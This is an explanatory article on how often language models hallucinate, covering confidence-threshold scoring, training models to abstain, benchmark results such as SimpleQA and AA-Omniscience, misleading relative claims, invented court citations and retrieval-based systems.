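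This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

Error penalties are an old idea. The proposal's newer part is to state the threshold in the question, and to do so in mainstream benchmarks as well as specialist tests of hallucination. When the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more often will score higher under a small penalty and one that abstains more often will score higher under a large penalty, so developers can argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold allows one model to be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

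Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It is 99% confident of its answers to 400 of them, 80% confident of another 300, and 30% confident of the last 300, and its confidence matches how often it is right. If it answers every question, the expected number of errors is 4 + 60 + 210 = 274. The table compares this policy with two more cautious ones and scores all three under different penalties.

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 3 ($t$ = 75%) | Score with penalty 19 ($t$ = 95%) |
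|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 726 | 274 | 726 | −96 | −4,480 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 700 | 636 | 64 | 636 | 444 | −580 |
| Answer above 95% confidence | 400 | 396 | 4 | 396 | 384 | 320 |

Each policy scores highest under the penalty that matches it. The number of right answers given up per error avoided also rises steeply with the threshold. Raising the threshold from zero to 75% avoids 210 errors and gives up 90 right answers. Raising it to 95% avoids only 60 more errors and gives up another 240 right answers. The model can avoid the last 4 errors only by declining all the remaining questions, giving up another 396 right answers.

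### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. In their announcement, Kalai and colleagues used it to compare o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, with a small version of GPT-5. They reran the test for the Nature paper, once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction telling the model to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

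| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Announcement, 2025 | Small GPT-5 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rerun, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, plain questions | Small GPT-5 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Rerun, told to guess | Small GPT-5 | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

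On the plain questions, a leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made about three times as many errors as the small GPT-5 model. The GPT-5 model mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When it was told to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

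Abstaining made this model much better than its predecessor on obscure facts, but when it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it scores −4 per 100 questions on the 2025 figures, compared with −51 for o4-mini and zero for a program that always abstains.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to make models abstain without retraining them. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. In February 2026 they tested this on four models that were then at or near the frontier. Their rounded scores imply that GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42% and the share of questions it answered fell from 93% to 56%. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from about 28% to 9%, and its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. These are good trade-offs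 for anyone who minds errors more than missing answers, but the method doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

### Training models to abstain

The most direct remedy is to change the reward during alignment tuning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with $t$ = 50%. The training algorithm samples a group of replies to each question, then makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

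Suppose the group contains one abstention and one false answer. If every reply that isn't correct receives −1, both replies score the average and training favors neither. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the average of −0.5, so training favors it. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer gets the highest reward, and training pushes the model towards answering.

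Wei and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was correct, and then trained the model to imitate the labels. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answering without retrieval.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Share of given answers that were wrong |
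|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 62% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 63% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 51.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning made the model answer fewer questions, but its answers were no more reliable. Right and wrong answers fell in about the same proportion, as if the model had abstained at random. The three-way reward produced nearly the same coverage with far fewer errors, so the model had learned something about which questions it would get wrong. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward reduced right answers by 5.7 points and errors by 42.8 points.

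The trade-off was worse for Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. Its errors fell from 70.6% to 12.9%, but its right answers fell from 28.6% to 18.6%, and it answered fewer than a third of the questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, about two thirds of the answers Llama gave were wrong. A model with accurate confidence that followed a 50% threshold would get less than half of its answers wrong.

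The reward can also teach a model to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when a weak model's groups often contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions earn the highest reward in these groups, so the model abstains more, until whole groups consist of abstentions. All the rewards in a group are then equal, and the model stops learning from that question even if it could have learned to answer it.

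Several research teams have adjusted the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the credit for abstaining and finds that moderate credit can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the value of an abstention during training according to the mix of replies in each group. Pan, Zhao and colleagues report no loss of baseline accuracy, but their method beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, which suggests that the fixed reward is hard to improve on consistently.

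Developers could also intervene earlier, during pretraining, by penalizing "I don't know" less than other wrong predictions. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that this might have undesirable consequences, because researchers don't fully understand why the standard pretraining objective works so well.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

A threshold only works if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 questions, the model is right on only 90% of the 400 questions where its confidence is 99%. A threshold of 95% then leaves 40 errors instead of 4, and raising the threshold to 98% doesn't remove any of them.

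Current evidence suggests that overconfidence is common. When Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in the question, the four frontier models they tested abstained more as it rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports an even weaker response from frontier models in 2025. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and erred more than 10% of the time, even when the penalties made abstaining the better choice.

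Models also vary greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify bacteria with made-up names. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species, yet 33.6% of the replies assigned the nonexistent species to a category. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Both models are small, so training is a more likely cause of the gap than size. GPT-5-nano's result is encouraging, but a made-up name is an easier case than a real species the model has learned a little about.

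Asking a model to state its confidence instead of abstaining doesn't avoid the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They also point out that a well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. A model that answers every question wrong and gives each answer 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the percentages will still be misled.

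### Long answers and impatient users

Most of these experiments use questions with one short answer, but a biography might contain fifty separate claims. If each claim is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. For a 95% chance of a biography with no errors, each claim would need to be about 99.9% likely to be right. Real errors tend to cluster, as when a model confuses two people with the same name, so the actual chance of getting every claim right may be somewhat higher.

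A model that declines to write the biography withholds the claims it has right along with the doubtful ones. It can instead leave out only the doubtful claims or make them less specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". But their scoring rule has only three categories and doesn't specify how much credit a vague answer should get.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) addresses long answers with an all-or-nothing reward that penalizes a reply if any of its content is incorrect. This method reduced hallucination the most consistently of the reinforcement-learning methods compared, in both long and short answers, and the models learned to abstain when uncertain. Such a reward also favors shorter replies, because each added claim is another chance to lose it.

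The same paper partly supports the objection that users prefer answers. When the researchers instead rewarded replies that a language model judged good overall, the hallucination rate in long answers rose to 65.4%. A judge model is only a rough substitute for a human reader, but developers widely use such judges, and both are likely to rate a fluent, complete reply highly.

Users also differ in how much an error matters to them. Someone settling a pub argument may want a guess at 60% confidence, while a nurse checking a dose may want no answer below 99.9%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold in their prompts, so the developer must choose a default for everyone. A competitor can always make its product seem more helpful by choosing a lower threshold.

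## How often current models hallucinate

A model's published hallucination rate depends partly on the default threshold its developer sets for abstaining. Published rates are hard to compare because testers divide the number of errors by different totals. Many of the figures quoted in late 2026 come from the AA-Omniscience test, whose percentages are easy to misread.

### What the rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models have to answer from what is stored in their weights, without web search. The current version, v1.1, has only 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become so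 easy that they no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 that it had published and developers could have trained on. It then added new questions and corrected faulty ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

A separate language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Let $c$ be the share of questions a model gets right, $w$ the share it gets wrong, and $u$ the share with a partial answer or none. The hallucination rate is

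$$h = \frac{w}{w+u} = \frac{w}{1-c}.$$

It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A user may care more about $w$, the number of errors per question asked, or about $w/(c+w)$, the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has given one. (The second formula leaves out partial answers.)

These three numbers can differ widely. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, confuses the denominators. It defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, yet reports a model with 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination, which can't both be shares of the same total.

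### The leading models of late 2026

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon's net score was 54 and its hallucination rate was 11%. Writing the net score as a fraction $N$, we can recover the accuracy from these two figures:

$$c = \frac{N+h}{1+h} = \frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11} \approx 0.586.$$

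Carbon therefore answered about 58.6% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 41.4%, or about 4.6% of all the questions. Since it gave a definite answer to about 63% of the questions, about 7% of its definite answers were wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon did not have the lowest hallucination rate, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called it the model least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released about two weeks earlier. Carbon's 4.6 errors per 100 questions is easy to confuse with Argon's 4% rate, but the two figures have different denominators.

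The table converts the published figures for four models in their listed settings. Artificial Analysis' summary gives an accuracy only for Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon's accuracy is calculated above. The rankings limit the possible accuracies of the other two, because Argon is outside the top three by net score and Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting is outside the top three by accuracy. All figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

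| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49 at most | 2 to 4 | 4% | 4% or more |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 4.6 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 at most | 18 at most | 53% at most | 21% at most |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy in the ranking, but almost a quarter of its answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, it got about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. It may be more useful than Carbon to a user who can check each answer in seconds, but it is a poor choice for someone who will act on its answers unchecked. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable 5.1 about −130, although the test didn't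 tell either model to aim for that threshold.

Google's two models show the same trade-off. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon gets at least nine or ten more right than Argon and perhaps two or three more wrong. That is worthwhile for most purposes, and it gives Carbon the better net score even though its hallucination rate is nearly three times as high.

The sample is large enough to support these comparisons. Carbon made about 138 errors on 3,000 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.9% to 5.4% for its error rate per question. Mistakes by the grader could matter more than sampling error. If the grader wrongly marked one in a hundred of Carbon's correct answers as incorrect, those would make up about an eighth of Carbon's recorded errors. As models improve, grading mistakes will make up a larger share of recorded errors, so testers will need more accurate grading.

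These error rates also don't represent ordinary use. Artificial Analysis picks difficult questions, but people also ask chatbots easy questions and questions about documents they have supplied. A model's strength varies by subject. In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

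Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the ranking above may already have changed. Artificial Analysis reported on Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 and on GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 November.

### A rate near 1% from a very small model

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking of September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. Judging by its name, it has about a billion parameters, far too few to store many obscure facts. G9v3-3B, another small model, had the next lowest rate, at 12%.

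By the definition of the rate, MiniCPM5-1B abstained or gave a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave at most about one wrong answer per 100 questions. That is fewer than Carbon gave, but the figure doesn't show how many questions MiniCPM5-1B got right.

Suppose a model answers 5% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 1%. Per 100 questions, it makes 0.95 errors and leaves 94 without a full answer, so 16% of the answers it gives are wrong. If its accuracy were only 1%, it would make 0.99 errors per 100 questions, and half of its answers would be wrong. The hallucination rate is 1% in both cases, and a program that always abstained would score better, at 0%.

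A low hallucination rate is therefore impressive only alongside high accuracy. Small models can learn to abstain, as GPT-5-nano did with the made-up bacteria, while large models often fail to. In the 2025 results, larger models with public weights were generally more accurate, but Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was lower, at 51%.

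Accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score that developers like to quote, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model with Carbon's results would raise its expected score by answering one more question only if its chance of being right were above about 58%. The penalty for an error depends on how many questions the model fails to answer correctly, so the threshold varies between models, which is odd for a scoring rule. Still, the index gives developers a reason to teach models to abstain, unlike the nine benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

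### Progress since 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8 and a hallucination rate of 48%, which implies about 36 right answers and 31 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another.

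Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead later that month. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which together mean about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions. The model answered many more questions correctly than its rivals but abstained on only a small share of the rest. Its hallucination rate was higher than Grok 4's 64%, even though its net score was better.

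A year later, Carbon's accuracy was only about five points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but it made about one-ninth as many errors per question. Most of Google's improvement on this test therefore came from abstaining on questions the model would have got wrong. The change in test version is unlikely to explain the improvement, since most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original.

The best figures for the whole field improved too. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for Grok 4.20, and a highest accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5. By November the lowest rate was 4%, for Argon, and the highest accuracy was 68%, for Fable 5.1. No model has yet achieved both, but one that did would make only about 1.3 errors per 100 questions.

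People still cite an older set of results as evidence that hallucination is getting worse. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported that both hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about public figures. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that both figures are shares of all questions.

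| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that were wrong | Rate as AA-Omniscience defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 57% | 75% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate claims as well as more false ones. That fits the results for o3, which was both right and wrong more often than o1, but not those for o4-mini, a smaller model that was right less often than o1 and wrong three times as often. Which of the two newer models hallucinated more depends on how errors are counted. o4-mini made more errors per question, but o3 was more likely to invent an answer when it didn't have the right one.

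Later reasoning models didn't continue the rise in hallucination seen in the PersonQA results. The small GPT-5 reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025 made about a third as many errors on SimpleQA as o4-mini, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Some commentators had taken the PersonQA results to mean that training models to reason makes them hallucinate, which was a reasonable worry in the spring of 2025. The figures are better read as a consequence of developers rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones.

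### Easy questions, asked again and again

AA-Omniscience consists of hard questions, each posed once. Users may be more surprised when a model fails at an easy task that it managed the day before. In November 2026, Google announced a test of whether a model solves elementary tasks, and slight variations of them, every time, in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The test consists of 544 prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

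This is a much stricter standard than solving a task once. If a model succeeds with probability $q$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on all $k$ attempts is $q^k$.

If a model is right 98% of the time on every prompt, it is practically certain to be right at least once in four attempts, so a test that counts only the best attempt would record it as perfect. But it would be right all four times on only about 92% of prompts, and all 20 times in 20 attempts on about 67%.

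Models that fail in very different ways can also get about the same score for succeeding every time. A model that is always right on 92 prompts out of 100 and right half the time on the other eight would score about 92% over four attempts, as would the model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt. The first model's developer could look for what the eight prompts have in common. The second model's failures are spread evenly across prompts, so its developer has no such group to examine and its users can't predict which answer to distrust.

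Some failures on such a test are not hallucinations in the sense of invented facts. Misreading the neon sign, for example, is an error about material the user supplied, though the model still states something false as if it were true. The proofs about rare facts don't explain these errors, because the prompts don't depend on anything that appeared only once in the training text. They are more like counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which a better model can learn to do. Google says frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release, as one would expect with errors of this kind.

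Google develops some of the models tested on the exam, so results from outside testers would be more credible than its own. The company has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding these questions will keep the exam difficult but make scores from different dates harder to compare, because a model's score could fall even if the model improved.

### "52.5% fewer"

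Developers usually announce progress on hallucination as a relative reduction. "52.5% fewer" false claims could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 2% to 0.95%. A model with a 19% rate would still be unusable for most factual work, while one with a 0.95% rate might be good enough for much of it. Readers need to know at least one of the two absolute rates and which questions the developer asked.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 shows how much the choice of measure matters when comparing the model's reasoning version with o3. On prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on, GPT-5's share of factual claims containing an error was 65% smaller than o3's. Its share of replies with at least one major error was 78% smaller (4.8%, compared with 22% for o3). On SimpleQA without web access, its share of wrong answers was only 13% smaller (40%, compared with 46%). The 4.8% figure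 is the most relevant for everyday questions with search, while the 40% figure is more relevant for use without web access.

Another weakness of counting errors per claim is that padding lowers the rate. A reply with 2 false claims among 20 has an error rate of 10%. If the model adds 20 true, obvious claims, the rate falls to 5%, but the reader still receives the same 2 false claims. Counting replies with at least one error avoids this problem, though it favors models that write less.

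Google's announcement of Carbon is even harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, Google claims that Carbon cuts unsupported claims "twice as much" as Argon. Suppose an earlier model made unsupported claims in 10% of replies and Argon cut this by a fifth, to 8%. A cut twice as large would bring Carbon to 6%, a quarter below Argon's rate. If Google meant that Carbon makes half as many unsupported claims as Argon, the figure would be 4%. Without a baseline, nobody outside Google can tell whether either figure is close to Carbon's actual rate.

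Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Argon on AA-Omniscience. Both results could be true, since an unsupported claim in a long reply is a different error from a wrong answer to a question about an obscure fact. But a buyer who read only Google's claim would expect Carbon to make fewer errors of both kinds.

Developers also choose what to compare their models with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the documents Google published with that model and found that Google switched between two older Gemini models as the comparison, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was about flattery, not hallucination, but a developer can do the same with any relative figure. The model card still lists hallucinations among Argon's limitations.

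Relative claims have some value. If a developer runs the same prompts and grader on an old model and a new one, many of the test's faults affect both and partly cancel out. The comparison can be good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, though it is weak evidence about whether the new model is good enough.

### Court filings with invented citations

The most visible recent hallucinations have been in court. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since kept a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. Commentators sometimes cite its growth as proof that models are hallucinating more.

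The count can't be turned into a rate, because nobody records how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with a language model. Suppose people file 100,000 such documents in one year and 1% contain an invented case, which makes 1,000 bad filings. If they file 500,000 the next year and the share falls to 0.4%, the number of bad filings doubles to 2,000, although the risk in each filing has dropped by more than half.

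The number of recorded cases also depends on detection, since a fake citation enters the database only if an opponent or a judge looks up the case and the court then mentions the problem in a decision. Judges who have read about earlier cases are presumably more likely to check. If courts caught 20% of the bad filings in the first year of the example and 40% in the second, the number of recorded cases would quadruple, from 200 to 800.

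Each entry also involves a human failure, because somebody signed the document without looking up the citations. The decision may not identify the model and may come months after the filing, so a case from 2026 can involve a free chatbot from 2025. The count would also miss a real case cited for a holding it doesn't contain, unless somebody read the case closely enough to object.

The database is still good evidence that people keep filing invented citations in court without checking them. To estimate the rate, a researcher could draw a random sample of filings, verify every citation, and find out which filers had used a model.

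## Keeping facts outside the weights

Some legal research tools search a database of real cases and pass the results to a language model, so the model doesn't have to rely on its memory alone. Some vendors advertised such tools as free of hallucinations. In a study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested that claim by putting more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often without a legal database. The tools have changed since the study.

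A model that looks up facts can still state falsehoods, because the lookup can go wrong and the model usually writes the answer in its own words.

### From question to sourced answer

A typical retrieval system works in five steps, and each can introduce its own kind of error:

1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into a search. It may drop a detail that matters, such as the year or the country, or it may not search at all.
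2. **Search.** Software compares the query with the stored documents, often by converting both into lists of numbers and finding the documents whose numbers are closest. The right document may be missing or out of date, and the closest match may concern another person with the same name.
3. **Selection.** The system keeps a few of the results. It may discard the passage that contains the answer and keep others that only share its vocabulary.
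4. **Reading.** The model takes in the selected text along with the question. It may attach a fact to the wrong subject or overlook an exception.
5. **Writing.** The model composes a reply, and it may add a detail that none of the passages contain.

If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 86% of the time. A user who sees a link beside a wrong answer can't tell which step failed without opening the link, and sometimes not even then.

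When a model decides whether to search, the decision depends on how well it can judge its own knowledge. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) gave several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models guessed more often about the obscure items than about the invented ones, where they were more likely to abstain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains traces of the obscure items, which give a model just enough to guess from. A model that searches only when it is unsure may therefore fail to look up obscure items, where it most needs to search.

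The search can also return relevant text that doesn't contain the answer. The system should then abstain or search again. In 2025, Joren and colleagues found that large models usually answered well when the retrieved text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't.

### Errors with the right passages in hand

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, examined the last two steps separately by supplying the models with passages. They chose 989 questions about daily life, gave each model three retrieved passages per question, and told it to answer only from those passages. They also asked the models to summarize news articles and to describe restaurants and bars using a structured record and a few customer reviews. Two people checked each of the nearly 18,000 replies and marked every stretch of text that contradicted the supplied material or went beyond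 it.

The table gives the share of replies with at least one marked error for three of the six models, all from 2023.

| Model | Answers to questions | News summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6% | 5.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 46.0% | 86.0% |

Some of the errors were misreadings. In one example, a passage about pregnancy recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 and said the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model wrote that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures. In the business descriptions, some models treated a blank entry as a "no", so when a record had nothing about reservations, they wrote that the restaurant doesn't take them.

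Additions were far more common than contradictions, especially in the answers to questions. Niu and colleagues marked an addition as a hallucination even if it might be true, such as the name of a local official the passages didn't mention. Their figures therefore measure faithfulness to the supplied text, and the share of replies containing a falsehood was probably lower. But a company that uses retrieval to make its chatbot repeat only approved documents would count every addition as a failure.

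The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B shows that better models make fewer errors when given the right text, but none of the six models had an error rate of zero.

### The claim of "100% elimination"

The company Acurai claims to have eliminated these errors with a method of the same name. Wood and Forbes (2024), who both work there, report a perfect score for the method in *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*.

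Acurai is based on the theory that a model hallucinates when it confuses two things with similar names or descriptions. In one cited case, someone gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a list of facts about calcium and asked it to extract the facts about magnesium. It returned calcium's properties as magnesium's. Acurai tries to prevent this by splitting a question about both metals into separate questions, rewriting the passages as short, self-contained statements, and giving the model only the statements relevant to each question. It also replaces confusing names and reference numbers with placeholders, then restores the originals.

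The method is sensible and may well reduce misreadings. The evidence for "100%" comes from 37 prompts in the RAGTruth data on which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had contradicted the passages it was given. Wood and Forbes ran the rewritten prompts through the same models and judged for themselves whether the new answers deviated from the original passages. They found no deviations and published the answers so that others could check them.

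Some of the improvement could be luck, because they selected only failures, which a model might not repeat. The procedure they list doesn't include rerunning the original prompts for comparison. They also left out the prompts that had produced unsupported additions, the more common kind of error.

The test also can't detect new errors that the rewriting introduces. The RAGTruth annotators found no errors in 1,855 of the two models' answers. If Acurai corrected all 37 failures but spoiled 3% of those good answers, it would create about 56 new errors and still score 100%. Such errors are plausible. In the paper's own worked example, a passage describes calcium as a poor conductor of electricity compared with most metals, but the rewritten version describes it only as a conductor.

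Wood and Forbes calculate a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for their result. Even if that interval is right, the method could fail on up to about one in eleven cases of the kind they tested. They define a hallucination as any deviation from the supplied text, so a chatbot that repeats a false statement from a company's brochure would count as hallucination-free. They acknowledge that each question came with only three passages, almost all of them relevant, whereas many real systems send the model hundreds. Their experiment leaves out the query, search and selection steps.

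### Web search and long answers

Search works very well for short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. They estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA questions have faulty reference answers, so little room for improvement remains. Without web access, GPT-5 got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong.

HalluHard tests longer answers, in conversations where each reply can build on earlier mistakes. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge looks for each source, reads the full text where it can, and decides whether the source exists as described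 and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge instead looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that don't exist, and it marks the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds one.

For their main results, Fan and colleagues used 500 of the questions and up to five claims from each reply. The table shows the hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025, each at its default reasoning effort.

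| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but the benefit varied by subject. Rates rose for Opus in programming and GPT-5.2 in law, but both increases were small enough to be chance. Search clearly did little for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, 200 of which Fan and colleagues took from the study by Magesh and colleagues.

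These percentages count true claims with the wrong source as hallucinations, so they don't measure the share of false statements. A model without search has to cite its sources from memory, which is much harder than remembering the facts, so some of the improvement comes from search making it easier to cite. In a check on about 120 claims, the judge disagreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 12% of its decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

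On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately.

| Model | Faulty reference | Content not supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed 77% of the faulty references but only 30% of the unsupported content. For Opus, the reductions were 82% and 65%. A model can cite a real paper using only the title and address from the search results, but it has to read the paper to describe it correctly, and many of the papers were PDF files that the models couldn't open from the links. One of the study's examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over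 time.

Opus may have done better partly because it cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia entries are easier to open and summarize than papers, but a researcher may have wanted the paper.

Answers can become more accurate even as the pages they cite support them less often. Oumi, an AI company, found this in a study of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google objected to the study. An unhelpful link does no harm to readers who believe an accurate answer without checking it, but it leaves careful readers unable to confirm the answer.

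### Models trained to look facts up

In all these systems, the model still has many imperfectly learned facts in its weights, which it can mix with what it retrieves. Some researchers have tried to keep those facts out of the weights from the start.

*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes an early design with a legal purpose. The model is trained only on text with permissive licences, and riskier text, such as copyrighted books, goes into a separate datastore. As the model writes, it can retrieve stored passages that resemble the text so far and use them to adjust its prediction of the next word. The researchers measured perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting real text. Without the datastore, the model did poorly on subjects that its training text didn't cover. With it, the model came much closer to Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions, and sometimes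 did better. However, lower perplexity doesn't establish that a model invents fewer facts.

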